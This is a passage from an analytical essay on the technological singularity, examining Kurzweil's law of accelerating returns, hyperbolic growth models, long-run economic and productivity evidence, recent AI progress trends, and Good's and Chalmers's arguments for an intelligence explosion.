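In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) writes that most people expect the next few decades to bring about as much change as the last few did. He thinks they are badly wrong, because technology is an evolutionary process in which each stage supplies the tools for the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they used computers to work out many details of the next generation's design (Kurzweil, in Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?*). Better tools speed up the next stage, which then produces still better tools. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes better value, so the growth rate itself rises.

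Kurzweil accepts that each method, or paradigm, follows an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a levelling off. According to his law, when one paradigm stalls another takes over, so the overall curve keeps rising. To show this, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The plot spans five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The doubling time fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two years (1950 to 1966) and then to about one year by 2001. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, applies only to the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

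The handover between paradigms is the weakest part of the argument. Critics say that exponential trends eventually run out of resources, as rabbits do in a new habitat. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on human ingenuity, and that computing will not approach the physical limits of matter and energy this century. That is a reason to think a new paradigm will be possible, but it doesn't show that one must arrive on time, and his record for computing contains only four handovers. He also extends the law from computing to all technology, saying that its rate of progress doubles about every decade. This claim is much harder to check because "progress" has no unit as clear as calculations per second.

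Kurzweil estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Extrapolating the computing curve, he expected $1,000 to buy that capacity around 2023 and the capacity of the whole human race around 2049. He thought intelligence would require software as well as hardware, and that the most promising way to get the software was to scan the brain in detail and copy its design.

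In an interview with Science Friday, Ray Kurzweil recalled predicting in 1999 that by 2029 a computer would be able to do anything a human can do, which he called AGI. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, keeps that date and puts the singularity in 2045. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still stood by his forecasts.

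Kurzweil dates AGI and the singularity sixteen years apart, so he clearly does not think they are the same thing. His singularity also differs from Vinge's. A discussion of the book on the legal site JD Supra describes his AGI as matching the most expert humans in all fields, after which AI jumps to a "profoundly superhuman" level. According to the Next Big Idea Club's summary, he expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and pass it immediately. Passing human level would be the Singularity on Vinge's definition. Kurzweil uses the word for what he expects around 2045, when people will have merged with AI through links between brains and computers, as TIME described it, and become far more intelligent.

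Kurzweil defines the singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history", without mentioning intelligence. Superhuman minds enter his account because unenhanced humans could not think fast enough to keep progress accelerating. He therefore treats superhuman intelligence as the means to extremely fast progress, whereas Vinge treated the speed as a side effect of that intelligence.

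### Why an exponential curve has no special point

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially if it gains the same percentage. Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = g·x, where x is the quantity and g is a fixed growth rate, so the doubling time is also fixed. At 1 percent a year a bank balance doubles in about 70 years, and at 3 percent an economy doubles in about 23. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives these examples in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* and points out that exponential growth is very common and its dynamics are not strange. Computing is remarkable for how fast it has grown, about 60 percent a year if capacity doubles every 18 months.

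An exponential curve has no "knee", the point where people often say it turns sharply upwards. On a chart of something that doubles every year, the last three years take up seven-eighths of the height, whichever year the chart ends. If someone extends the chart by ten years and rescales it to fit the page, the apparent knee moves ten years later and the old one becomes part of the flat section. Kurzweil describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", but how vertical the line looks depends on the scale of the chart.

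Kurzweil also tells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The emperor starts to notice the amount only around the middle of the board, and Kurzweil says that computing had reached about the same point in 2001. But the middle is special only because a chessboard has 64 squares, and the emperor notices because the pile has become large compared with a rice field. An exponential can cross a line that matters to people, but something other than the curve has to define that line. For thinking machines, the obvious candidate is human intelligence, which is the threshold Vinge uses.

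Kurzweil has a partial answer, because he thinks computing grows faster than exponentially. In his simplest model, the power of computers is proportional to the knowledge of how to build them, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to the power of computers. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, which is an ordinary exponential. He then adds spending on computing, which grows exponentially too. The result is a double exponential, whose growth rate also rises exponentially. He fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data:

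calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The doubling time in this formula shrinks from about 14 months in 2000 to 8 months in 2045, but nothing in particular happens in 2045. By Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's capacity, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of about 45 million human brains in 2044 and 120 million in 2045, and the curve keeps rising in the same way afterwards. The choice of 2045 must therefore rest on a judgement about how much machine intelligence it would take to transform society. Kurzweil says that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture" and that growth rates remain finite.

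### How hyperbolic growth reaches infinity

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the quantity. The simplest case is dx/dt = a·x², where a is a constant. Dividing both sides by x² shows that 1/x falls by a every year. If x starts at x₀, 1/x falls from 1/x₀ to zero in 1/(a·x₀) years, at which point x is infinite. The full solution is x = x₀/(1 − a·x₀·t), where t is the time in years.

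Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 50 years, the second takes 25, the third 12.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. Exponential growth with a constant 50-year doubling time would double only twice in that century.

The formula reaches infinity at a finite date if dx/dt is proportional to x raised to any fixed exponent greater than 1, not just 2. An exponent of exactly 1 gives an exponential, and this is the case in Kurzweil's simplest model. He assumes that computer power is proportional to knowledge and calls the assumption conservative, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. If computer power instead rose with the square of knowledge, his equations would produce a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date.

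Felten argued that nobody has a theoretical basis for expecting such a literal singularity in machine intelligence. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks exponential growth will produce one, but it has less force against Vinge, who denied that he meant anything would become infinite. Felten also wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano corrected him in a comment on the post, pointing out that the human population's annual growth rate had risen from 0.001 percent to 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1 percent. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot keep rising indefinitely. He thought the useful question was whether technology leaves room for growth of 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would call a singularity even though it is finite.

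### Infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026

World population is also the subject of the most famous forecast from a hyperbola. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the observation that animals compete with one another, so a larger population usually grows more slowly. Humans can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. In that case a larger population might cope better with hazards and grow faster. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the number of people, N:

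dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where t is the year and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the values of t₀, K and k that fitted best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

With k at 0.99, the power of N in the growth equation is 2.01, almost exactly the x² case. The typical deviation from the estimates was about 7 percent. The researchers calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

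The decimal .87 puts doomsday in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday.

In 1960, 66.87 years remained until doomsday. Raised to the power 0.99, this is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.79 billion, about 7 percent below the real population of roughly 3 billion. In 2020, 6.87 years remained, which becomes 6.74, and the formula gives 26.6 billion, more than three times the real figure of about 7.8 billion. The formula also makes each doubling take about half of the time that remains, so by the end of 2025 the population should have been doubling in less time than a pregnancy takes. (The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, but its own equations give 0.50.)

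For more than thirty years the forecast did well. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was ahead of the forecast. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to decline around 1993.

The trend broke because people had fewer children. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026?* instead attributes the failure to the model, which did not include finite resources. Resources would have stopped the curve eventually, but falling birth rates did so first. The hyperbola depended on a loop in which more people made humanity more capable and greater capability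 led to more people. Humanity kept becoming more capable, but this no longer led to larger families, and two thousand years of data had shown no sign of this change.

Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. This is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper. In the paper's last section, von Foerster and colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate and reduce the average family to just over two children. The informatics researcher Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the whole forecast was tongue-in-cheek and was meant to show that past data are a poor guide to systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

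Vinge describes the singularity as a point where people must discard their models. In this episode, a population model did break down, and its formula had a mathematical singularity, but population growth then slowed. A formula that reaches infinity on a certain date must fail by then, if not sooner, but that date doesn't indicate whether the world will become stranger or calmer afterward.

### Three schools and their strong claims

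In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a strong claim, and he counts himself in the third.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so it speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. |
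| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which has produced all progress so far. The future will then be different in kind. | Predicting what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as intelligent, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology. If technology can produce greater intelligence, the two form a loop that feeds itself. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence rapidly surges to superintelligence before it hits physical limits. |

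Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is someone who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. If the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, no curve can describe it. If minds that run on transistors take over the work of developing technology, progress should be far faster than a curve based on the work of human engineers would predict.

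The first conflict is real, but it concerns what happens after superhuman AI arrives. Using trends to predict when it will arrive doesn't contradict the idea of a horizon, and Vinge himself relied on hardware trends for his range of 2005 to 2030. Kurzweil also makes predictions well beyond the arrival. His computing forecasts run to 2059, and he expects nonbiological intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by the end of the century. He acknowledges that this contradicts the idea of an impenetrable horizon, but argues that people can reason abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life beyond it.

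The two theses could be reconciled if each were weakened a little. Someone might forecast the price of computing in 2059 without any idea of what superhuman minds would do with it, just as an insurance company can forecast how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. "Absolutely unpredictable" rules out such a forecast, but it is compatible with Vinge's milder claim of 1998 that progress would become less understandable than before.

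The second conflict is harder to settle and appears within Kurzweil's own essay. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, for whom one year would be like a millennium. If only design work took time, their speed alone could shorten a doubling time of 18 months to about 13 hours. Yet in his formula the doubling time falls only from 8 months in 2045 to 7 months in 2059. Kurzweil could reply that the formula already includes the help computers give their designers, and that the problems may get harder as fast as the designers get better. That is possible, but superhuman scientists would then have no visible effect on the curve, which is hard to reconcile with a rupture in history.

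The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, though Yudkowsky gives no example. Forecasting that intelligence will surge until it nears physical limits means forecasting what superhuman minds will do, which would be impossible if the event horizon were absolute.

None of these problems affects the core claims, which are compatible but independent. Change can feed on itself, produce minds greater than human, and speed up again because of them, while people remain unsure of the details. But technology could also accelerate for centuries without producing a superhuman mind, although Vinge doubted this, and a research group could build such a mind while most other technology stagnated. Evidence that progress has been speeding up is therefore at best indirect evidence for Vinge's Singularity.

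### Which of these ideas need AGI

The event horizon requires minds greater than human, which on Vinge's account could come without AGI. An intelligence explosion requires minds that can improve minds. Good was writing about machines, but Yudkowsky's example is people with brain-computer interfaces who use their greater intelligence to design better ones. The discussion site LessWrong also gives the example of people with genetically altered brains. These routes might be much slower than software that rewrites itself, because surgery takes time and so does growing up. The strong claim of a rapid surge therefore depends on machines much more than the core claim does.

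The accelerating-change thesis depends least on AGI. Kurzweil traces his law back through the wheel and the first tools to the first living cells, and the population growth in the 1960 paper accelerated for two thousand years without thinking machines. Kurzweil treats AGI as a milestone that the trend will reach around 2029. It becomes important to his argument only when unenhanced humans can no longer keep up, and there he relies on both thinking machines and people who have merged with them.

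## Whether technological progress has been accelerating

The accelerating-change thesis is partly a claim about history, so people can check it against the record. Steady exponential growth would not confirm it, because Kurzweil claims that the growth rate itself keeps rising for technology in general, not only for computers.

### The long record of economic growth

The best evidence for acceleration comes from estimates of world output over many thousands of years. These estimates are rough. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so economists infer early output largely from estimates of population.

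Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 such estimates going back two million years. He thought the record looked more like three periods of ordinary exponential growth than one smooth curve, with growth in each period more than a hundred times faster than in the one before.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When the mode became dominant |
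|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

This model's average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which also predicted infinite world output in 2004. The model's date for industry is late because the changeover was very gradual. When Hanson wrote, the economy was doubling about every 15 years, and in his model it was only partway to the full industrial rate.

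Hanson then asked what a fourth mode would look like. If it outpaced industry by about the same factor as earlier modes had outpaced their predecessors, the economy would double roughly every two weeks. The start date was much less certain. His estimates ranged from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumed the modes had in common, and two of the dates had already passed. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

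"Weakly" is right, since the forecast rests on two earlier transitions, or three if one counts the slow growth of animal brains before humans, as Hanson did. His preferred model also overestimated growth. It implies that growth around 2020 should have been halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or between 5 and 6 percent a year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world output doubled from 2000 to 2019, which works out to less than 4 percent a year.

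Hanson described the speed-up without committing himself to a cause. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed one. An invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it, so if each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large should improve its technology twice as fast. Kremer added the assumption, associated with Thomas Malthus, that population rises until people are back at subsistence. Better technology then means more people, and more people means faster improvement in technology. In symbols, with p for population, g for the inventiveness of each person and 1 − α for the importance of land in production:

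growth rate of population = g · p / (1 − α)

The population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, which gives essentially the same hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960, but with an economic explanation. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, by 0.073 percent from then until 1600, and by 2 percent in the 1960s.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By 1500, the regions' levels of technology did follow their size. The Old World led, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, whose people lacked even the boomerang. Flinders Island came last,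 as its inhabitants had died out. Five regions would fall into this order by chance once in 120 times. However, the regions differed in much besides size, and the model got their population densities wrong. It predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, while the estimate Kremer used is 0.36.

The most careful attempt to fit the whole record is Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He wanted a model that allowed for accidents such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry forward into later growth. Leaving out the technicalities, it says:

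growth rate of output = s · y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is world output, s is a rate of reinvestment and δ is a constant that mostly stands for decay. The exponent B matters most because growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if it is above zero. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of the economy would therefore raise its growth rate by nearly half.

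When the fitted model is run forward from 2019, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. The model ignores the limited supply of energy, for instance. When he added a natural resource that growth uses up to a similar model, output exploded briefly and then fell to zero. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than its steady growth over the past two centuries suggests, and that it could shoot up or collapse.

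The model also fits some periods badly. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and ran it forward many times, and actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the runs. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also far higher than the model predicted from earlier data, so its smooth curve misses the Industrial Revolution. Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. When Roodman instead used data starting a million years ago, the probability that humanity's economic growth would ever take off was only about 2 percent in the model.

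Much of the early population data may be worthless. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what he calls "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. He found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. Growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off jump explains that at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does.

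Paul Christiano replied that he accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to use, but pointed out that growth has risen continuously since 1500, the only period whose data Garfinkel trusts. He added that a model with several jumps should fit better because it has more adjustable numbers. Roodman replied that Garfinkel's essay mostly tests whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's model, although any value above zero would lead to a singularity. But he conceded that growth may accelerate in episodes, and he put "significant weight" on the possibility that all those episodes are in the past.

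Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient figures seem justified, but they don't change the fact that the world economy grows many times faster today than it did in antiquity. Kurzweil also needs a curve smooth enough to extend, and by Roodman's own account growth has been falling short of such a curve since 1960.

### Charts of great events

Kurzweil has also charted major events from the origin of life to the modern computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is ten times the last. The points lie close to a straight line, as if the gaps between major events had been shrinking steadily for billions of years.

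The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of events. The chart lists mammals, primates and humans as separate advances, and Myers noted that anyone could find similar branching points in the ancestry of cows.

Kevin Kelly objected to the horizontal axis of Kurzweil's chart. It measures time backwards from the present, so events always seem to crowd towards the date when the chart is drawn. In 1900 they would have seemed to crowd towards 1900. Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the present, and in September 2005 a writer at the Washington Monthly showed how odd the result is by extending it to the previous month. On the extended line, inventions as important as the telephone or the computer should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

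The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber pointed out that people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so a list of "notable" events may include fewer from earlier periods even if change has been steady.

Kurzweil responded by plotting events from 15 lists that other people had compiled, and the points again fell near a straight line. This is a fair answer to the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but it doesn't address Schmidhuber's worry, because the compilers all lived at about the same time and would tend to share a bias towards recent events. The new plot also used the same axis as before.

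One can avoid the problem with the axis by fitting a curve and estimating from the data the date at which the gaps shrink to nothing. Andrey Korotayev did this in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* with a series of events that Kurzweil had used, and got a hyperbola that ends around 2029. This is better than fixing the date in advance, but Schmidhuber's bias would also produce a date within a few decades of when people wrote the lists. Korotayev sees no reason to expect technology to speed up enormously near 2029. He thinks the date more likely marks the point after which the pace begins to slow, as world population growth did.

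### S-curves and innovation per head

The physicist Theodore Modis, who compiled one of the 15 lists, became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. He argues that Kurzweil has mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. The standard S-curve, the logistic, follows the equation

dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x/K)

where K is the limit that x approaches. While x is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is practically exponential. By the time x reaches half of K, its percentage growth rate has halved, and it goes on falling to zero. Data from the early years fit both curves about equally well, so they cannot settle which one a technology is on.

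Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology but says that a new S-curve takes over when an old one flattens. To check whether new curves were arriving, Modis looked in 2021 for milestones from the previous 20 years as important as the discovery of DNA's structure, nuclear energy, the transistor or the internet. He should have found five if the trend had held, but he found none.

A count of zero seems too low. Researchers developed CRISPR gene editing in that period, and the importance of a discovery is often clear only decades later. The count also ended just before large language models became widely known, and there would now be a strong case for including them. Even with both added, the total is well short of five. More importantly, Modis's count of milestones is as subjective as Kurzweil's.

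Jonathan Huebner, another physicist, looked for a less subjective measure. He divided counts of important innovations by the size of the world's population, and found that the rate per person peaked in the late nineteenth century and has fallen since. American patents per head peaked somewhat later. But patents are a poor measure of invention, because they can cover anything from a new drug to a slightly different bottle cap, companies keep many inventions secret, and governments change the rules on what can be patented.

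The main difficulty is that Huebner divided by population at all, and a better count would not remove it. Kremer argued that everybody can use an invention, whoever made it, so total innovation drives technology. According to Kremer's table, the world had about 1.3 billion people in 1875 and 5.3 billion in 1990. Innovation per person could have fallen by half over that time while total innovation doubled. Huebner's figures, if they are right, suggest that inventing has become harder for each person, but they don't show that technology as a whole has slowed down.

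### What the productivity figures show

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how hard inventing has become. They defined research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by the research effort. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

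Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" and the most awkward one for Kurzweil, because his argument began with them. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a regular pace, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s. The paper also reports declines in farming and medicine.

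Their estimate for the whole economy implies that each time the level of technology doubles, it takes about 8.6 times as much research to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. (Roodman reports an exponent of 3.1, and 2 to the power of 3.1 is about 8.6.) This evidence suggests that problems have been getting harder faster than tools have improved, even if Kurzweil is right that each generation of tools helps to build the next.

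Growth can still accelerate under these conditions if the amount of research rises fast enough. In Roodman's models, a richer economy can pay for more machines, education and people, all of which raise output further. Such an economy could settle at a constant size only if returns to research were much worse than Bloom and colleagues found. A colleague of his explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* why growth has nonetheless not risen since about 1880. When ideas get harder to find, exponential population growth only keeps technology growing at a steady rate. For growth to speed up, more output has to lead to more people, and falling birth rates have broken that link. Machines that could do research might replace the missing people, but that would be a new cause of acceleration rather than a continuation of the old trend.

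Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, found a slowdown in the growth of total factor productivity. This is the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, and it is the closest measure economists have of technological progress. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he puts it at 1.89 percent a year in the United States from 1920 to 1970 and 0.57 percent from 1970 to 1994. It recovered to 1.03 percent from 1994 to 2004, as the internet spread, then fell to 0.40 percent from 2004 to 2014. The fastest progress came with electricity, engines, plumbing and antibiotics, well before the personal computer.

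Gordon's critics usually answer that the statistics miss many improvements. A phone today does far more than a phone of 1990, and many useful websites are free. The economist William Nordhaus made this kind of case in 1997, and Brad De Long, whose figures Hanson used, added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for such improvements. Roodman left the adjustment out because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and nobody has measured by how much. The same objection applies to Gordon's critics, because counting the missed improvements would raise the growth rate in every period. It would turn a slowdown into an acceleration only if the statistics miss much more now than they did when people were getting their first electric lights.

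Nordhaus later tested the idea of a coming economic singularity directly in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He asked what would happen if computing kept getting cheaper very quickly. If companies can easily use it in place of labour and other equipment, they will buy more of it until it makes up nearly all of their inputs and the economy grows as fast as computing does. If they can't, computing will shrink to a small part of their costs, and the inputs that improve slowly will limit overall growth.

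The first possibility should show up in economic data years in advance. Productivity growth should pick up, capital should receive a rising share of national income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Nordhaus looked for these signs and several others, and most of the tests came out negative. Productivity growth was not picking up. Capital's share of income had risen, but so slowly that any takeoff would be many decades away. He concluded that the singularity "is not near". His data end in the late 2010s, before the recent boom in AI, so they are little evidence about the years since.

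Newer research casts doubt on whether technology grows exponentially at all. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that across countries and periods, productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If a country's productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 every year, it grows by 2 percent at first but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200, 50 years later. The yearly amount occasionally changes, and in the paper's long-run data it rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that the additive model beats the exponential one even when the statistical test starts out heavily favouring the exponential. Professional forecasters' predictions also fit the additive model better.

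If growth adds a constant amount each year, the percentage growth rate gradually falls except when something raises that amount. This is almost the opposite of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. It is closer to Hanson's account, in which long stretches of steady growth follow a few large jumps.

### Is AI the exception?

AI has advanced quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From September 2024 the best score rose by about 14 points a year. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score about a week later.

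Two models above a line hint at acceleration but do not yet establish a new trend. A point on the index is also not a natural unit like a dollar or a calculation per second, so ten points near the top may represent a much larger gain in what a system can do than ten points near the bottom. A straight line on the index therefore does not show whether useful ability is accelerating.

Computing power is easier to measure, and its growth has slowed. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Very few industries have ever grown 2.5-fold in a year, but this is still a deceleration by Kurzweil's standard, which requires the percentage growth rate to rise. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew faster,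 an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better suited to that work. Epoch expects that growth to slow too.

Even if AI is accelerating, technology as a whole may not be. Computing improved enormously in the decades after 1970, while Gordon's measure of progress fell. Even very fast growth in a field barely affects the total while that field is a small part of the economy. Hanson writes that processes growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down as its size begins to limit them.

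He adds that, very rarely, one of them remakes the economy instead. Christiano gave an example in his exchange with Garfinkel. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, then by the time it made up a tenth of the total it would be adding 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it would be adding 10. One field could speed up the whole economy this way, but the acceleration would begin only when that field became large, and it would be hard to predict from the centuries of data before then. Anyone who expects this has to argue from what AI can do, because the general history of technology provides little evidence for it.

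### What Vinge's idea loses if the thesis is wrong

On the evidence up to 2026, technological progress has sped up enormously over the past ten thousand years, probably in a few large jumps, but broad measures show no further speed-up over the past half-century. That is a serious problem for Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045, which assumes that change in general keeps accelerating. His forecast of AGI by 2029 is safer because it depends mainly on computing and AI software, which could keep improving rapidly even if medicine, housing and transport do not.

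Vinge's claim depends less on acceleration. He used hardware trends only to estimate when the singularity would happen, so a long slowdown in hardware would have pushed his dates back without changing his definition. Technical progress has to continue for people to create superhuman intelligence, but it can continue at a constant or even a falling percentage rate. Progress in a single line of research would be enough if that research succeeded.

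Some of the evidence against Kurzweil fits Vinge's expectation that hardware would stop improving unless people could automate the design work. Chipmakers have kept up the pace of improvement so far, but only by employing 18 times as many researchers.

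## Whether human-level AI would soon lead to superhuman AI

Vinge gave no argument for his claim that machines more intelligent than humans would follow human-level ones "shortly thereafter". The closest thing to an argument in his essay is a passage he quoted from I. J. Good.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the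 twentieth century.

Good's argument doesn't support Vinge's claim because it starts with a machine already more capable than people. A machine that only equals a good engineer can design roughly what a good engineer can, and people already have good engineers. Good also wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He evidently saw reaching that level as a research problem for people, and the intelligence explosion he describes begins only after they have solved it.

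### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers added the missing step as a separate premise. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) defined three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

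1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. Each line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or money, a ban on the research, and machines that are unwilling to build their successors. Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would have made the conclusion almost true by definition.

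Two details of the definitions make the second premise more demanding than it looks. A machine that only just qualifies as AI matches an average person, and it must surpass the cleverest person alive to count as AI+. Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a human-level machine that merely runs faster, which Vinge calls weakly superhuman, would still be AI and not AI+.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do so much faster. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, a forecast that now looks too cautious.

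The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that doing it better does not produce cleverer babies. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since once a simulated brain behaves like the original, making the simulation more accurate won't make it any smarter. By contrast, if a machine learning algorithm produces a human-level machine, engineers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer, and they should soon have a more intelligent one.

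Developers built today's leading systems by machine learning, so the premise fits them. Someone who rejects the premise has to explain why improvement would stop at about the human level. Perhaps humans are close to the greatest intelligence possible, or perhaps our ability to create intelligence happens to end at that level. Chalmers finds neither explanation very plausible. I think a narrower worry is more serious.

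Developers train language models largely on human writing, and a system that learns from people might improve quickly until it matched the best of them and only slowly after that.

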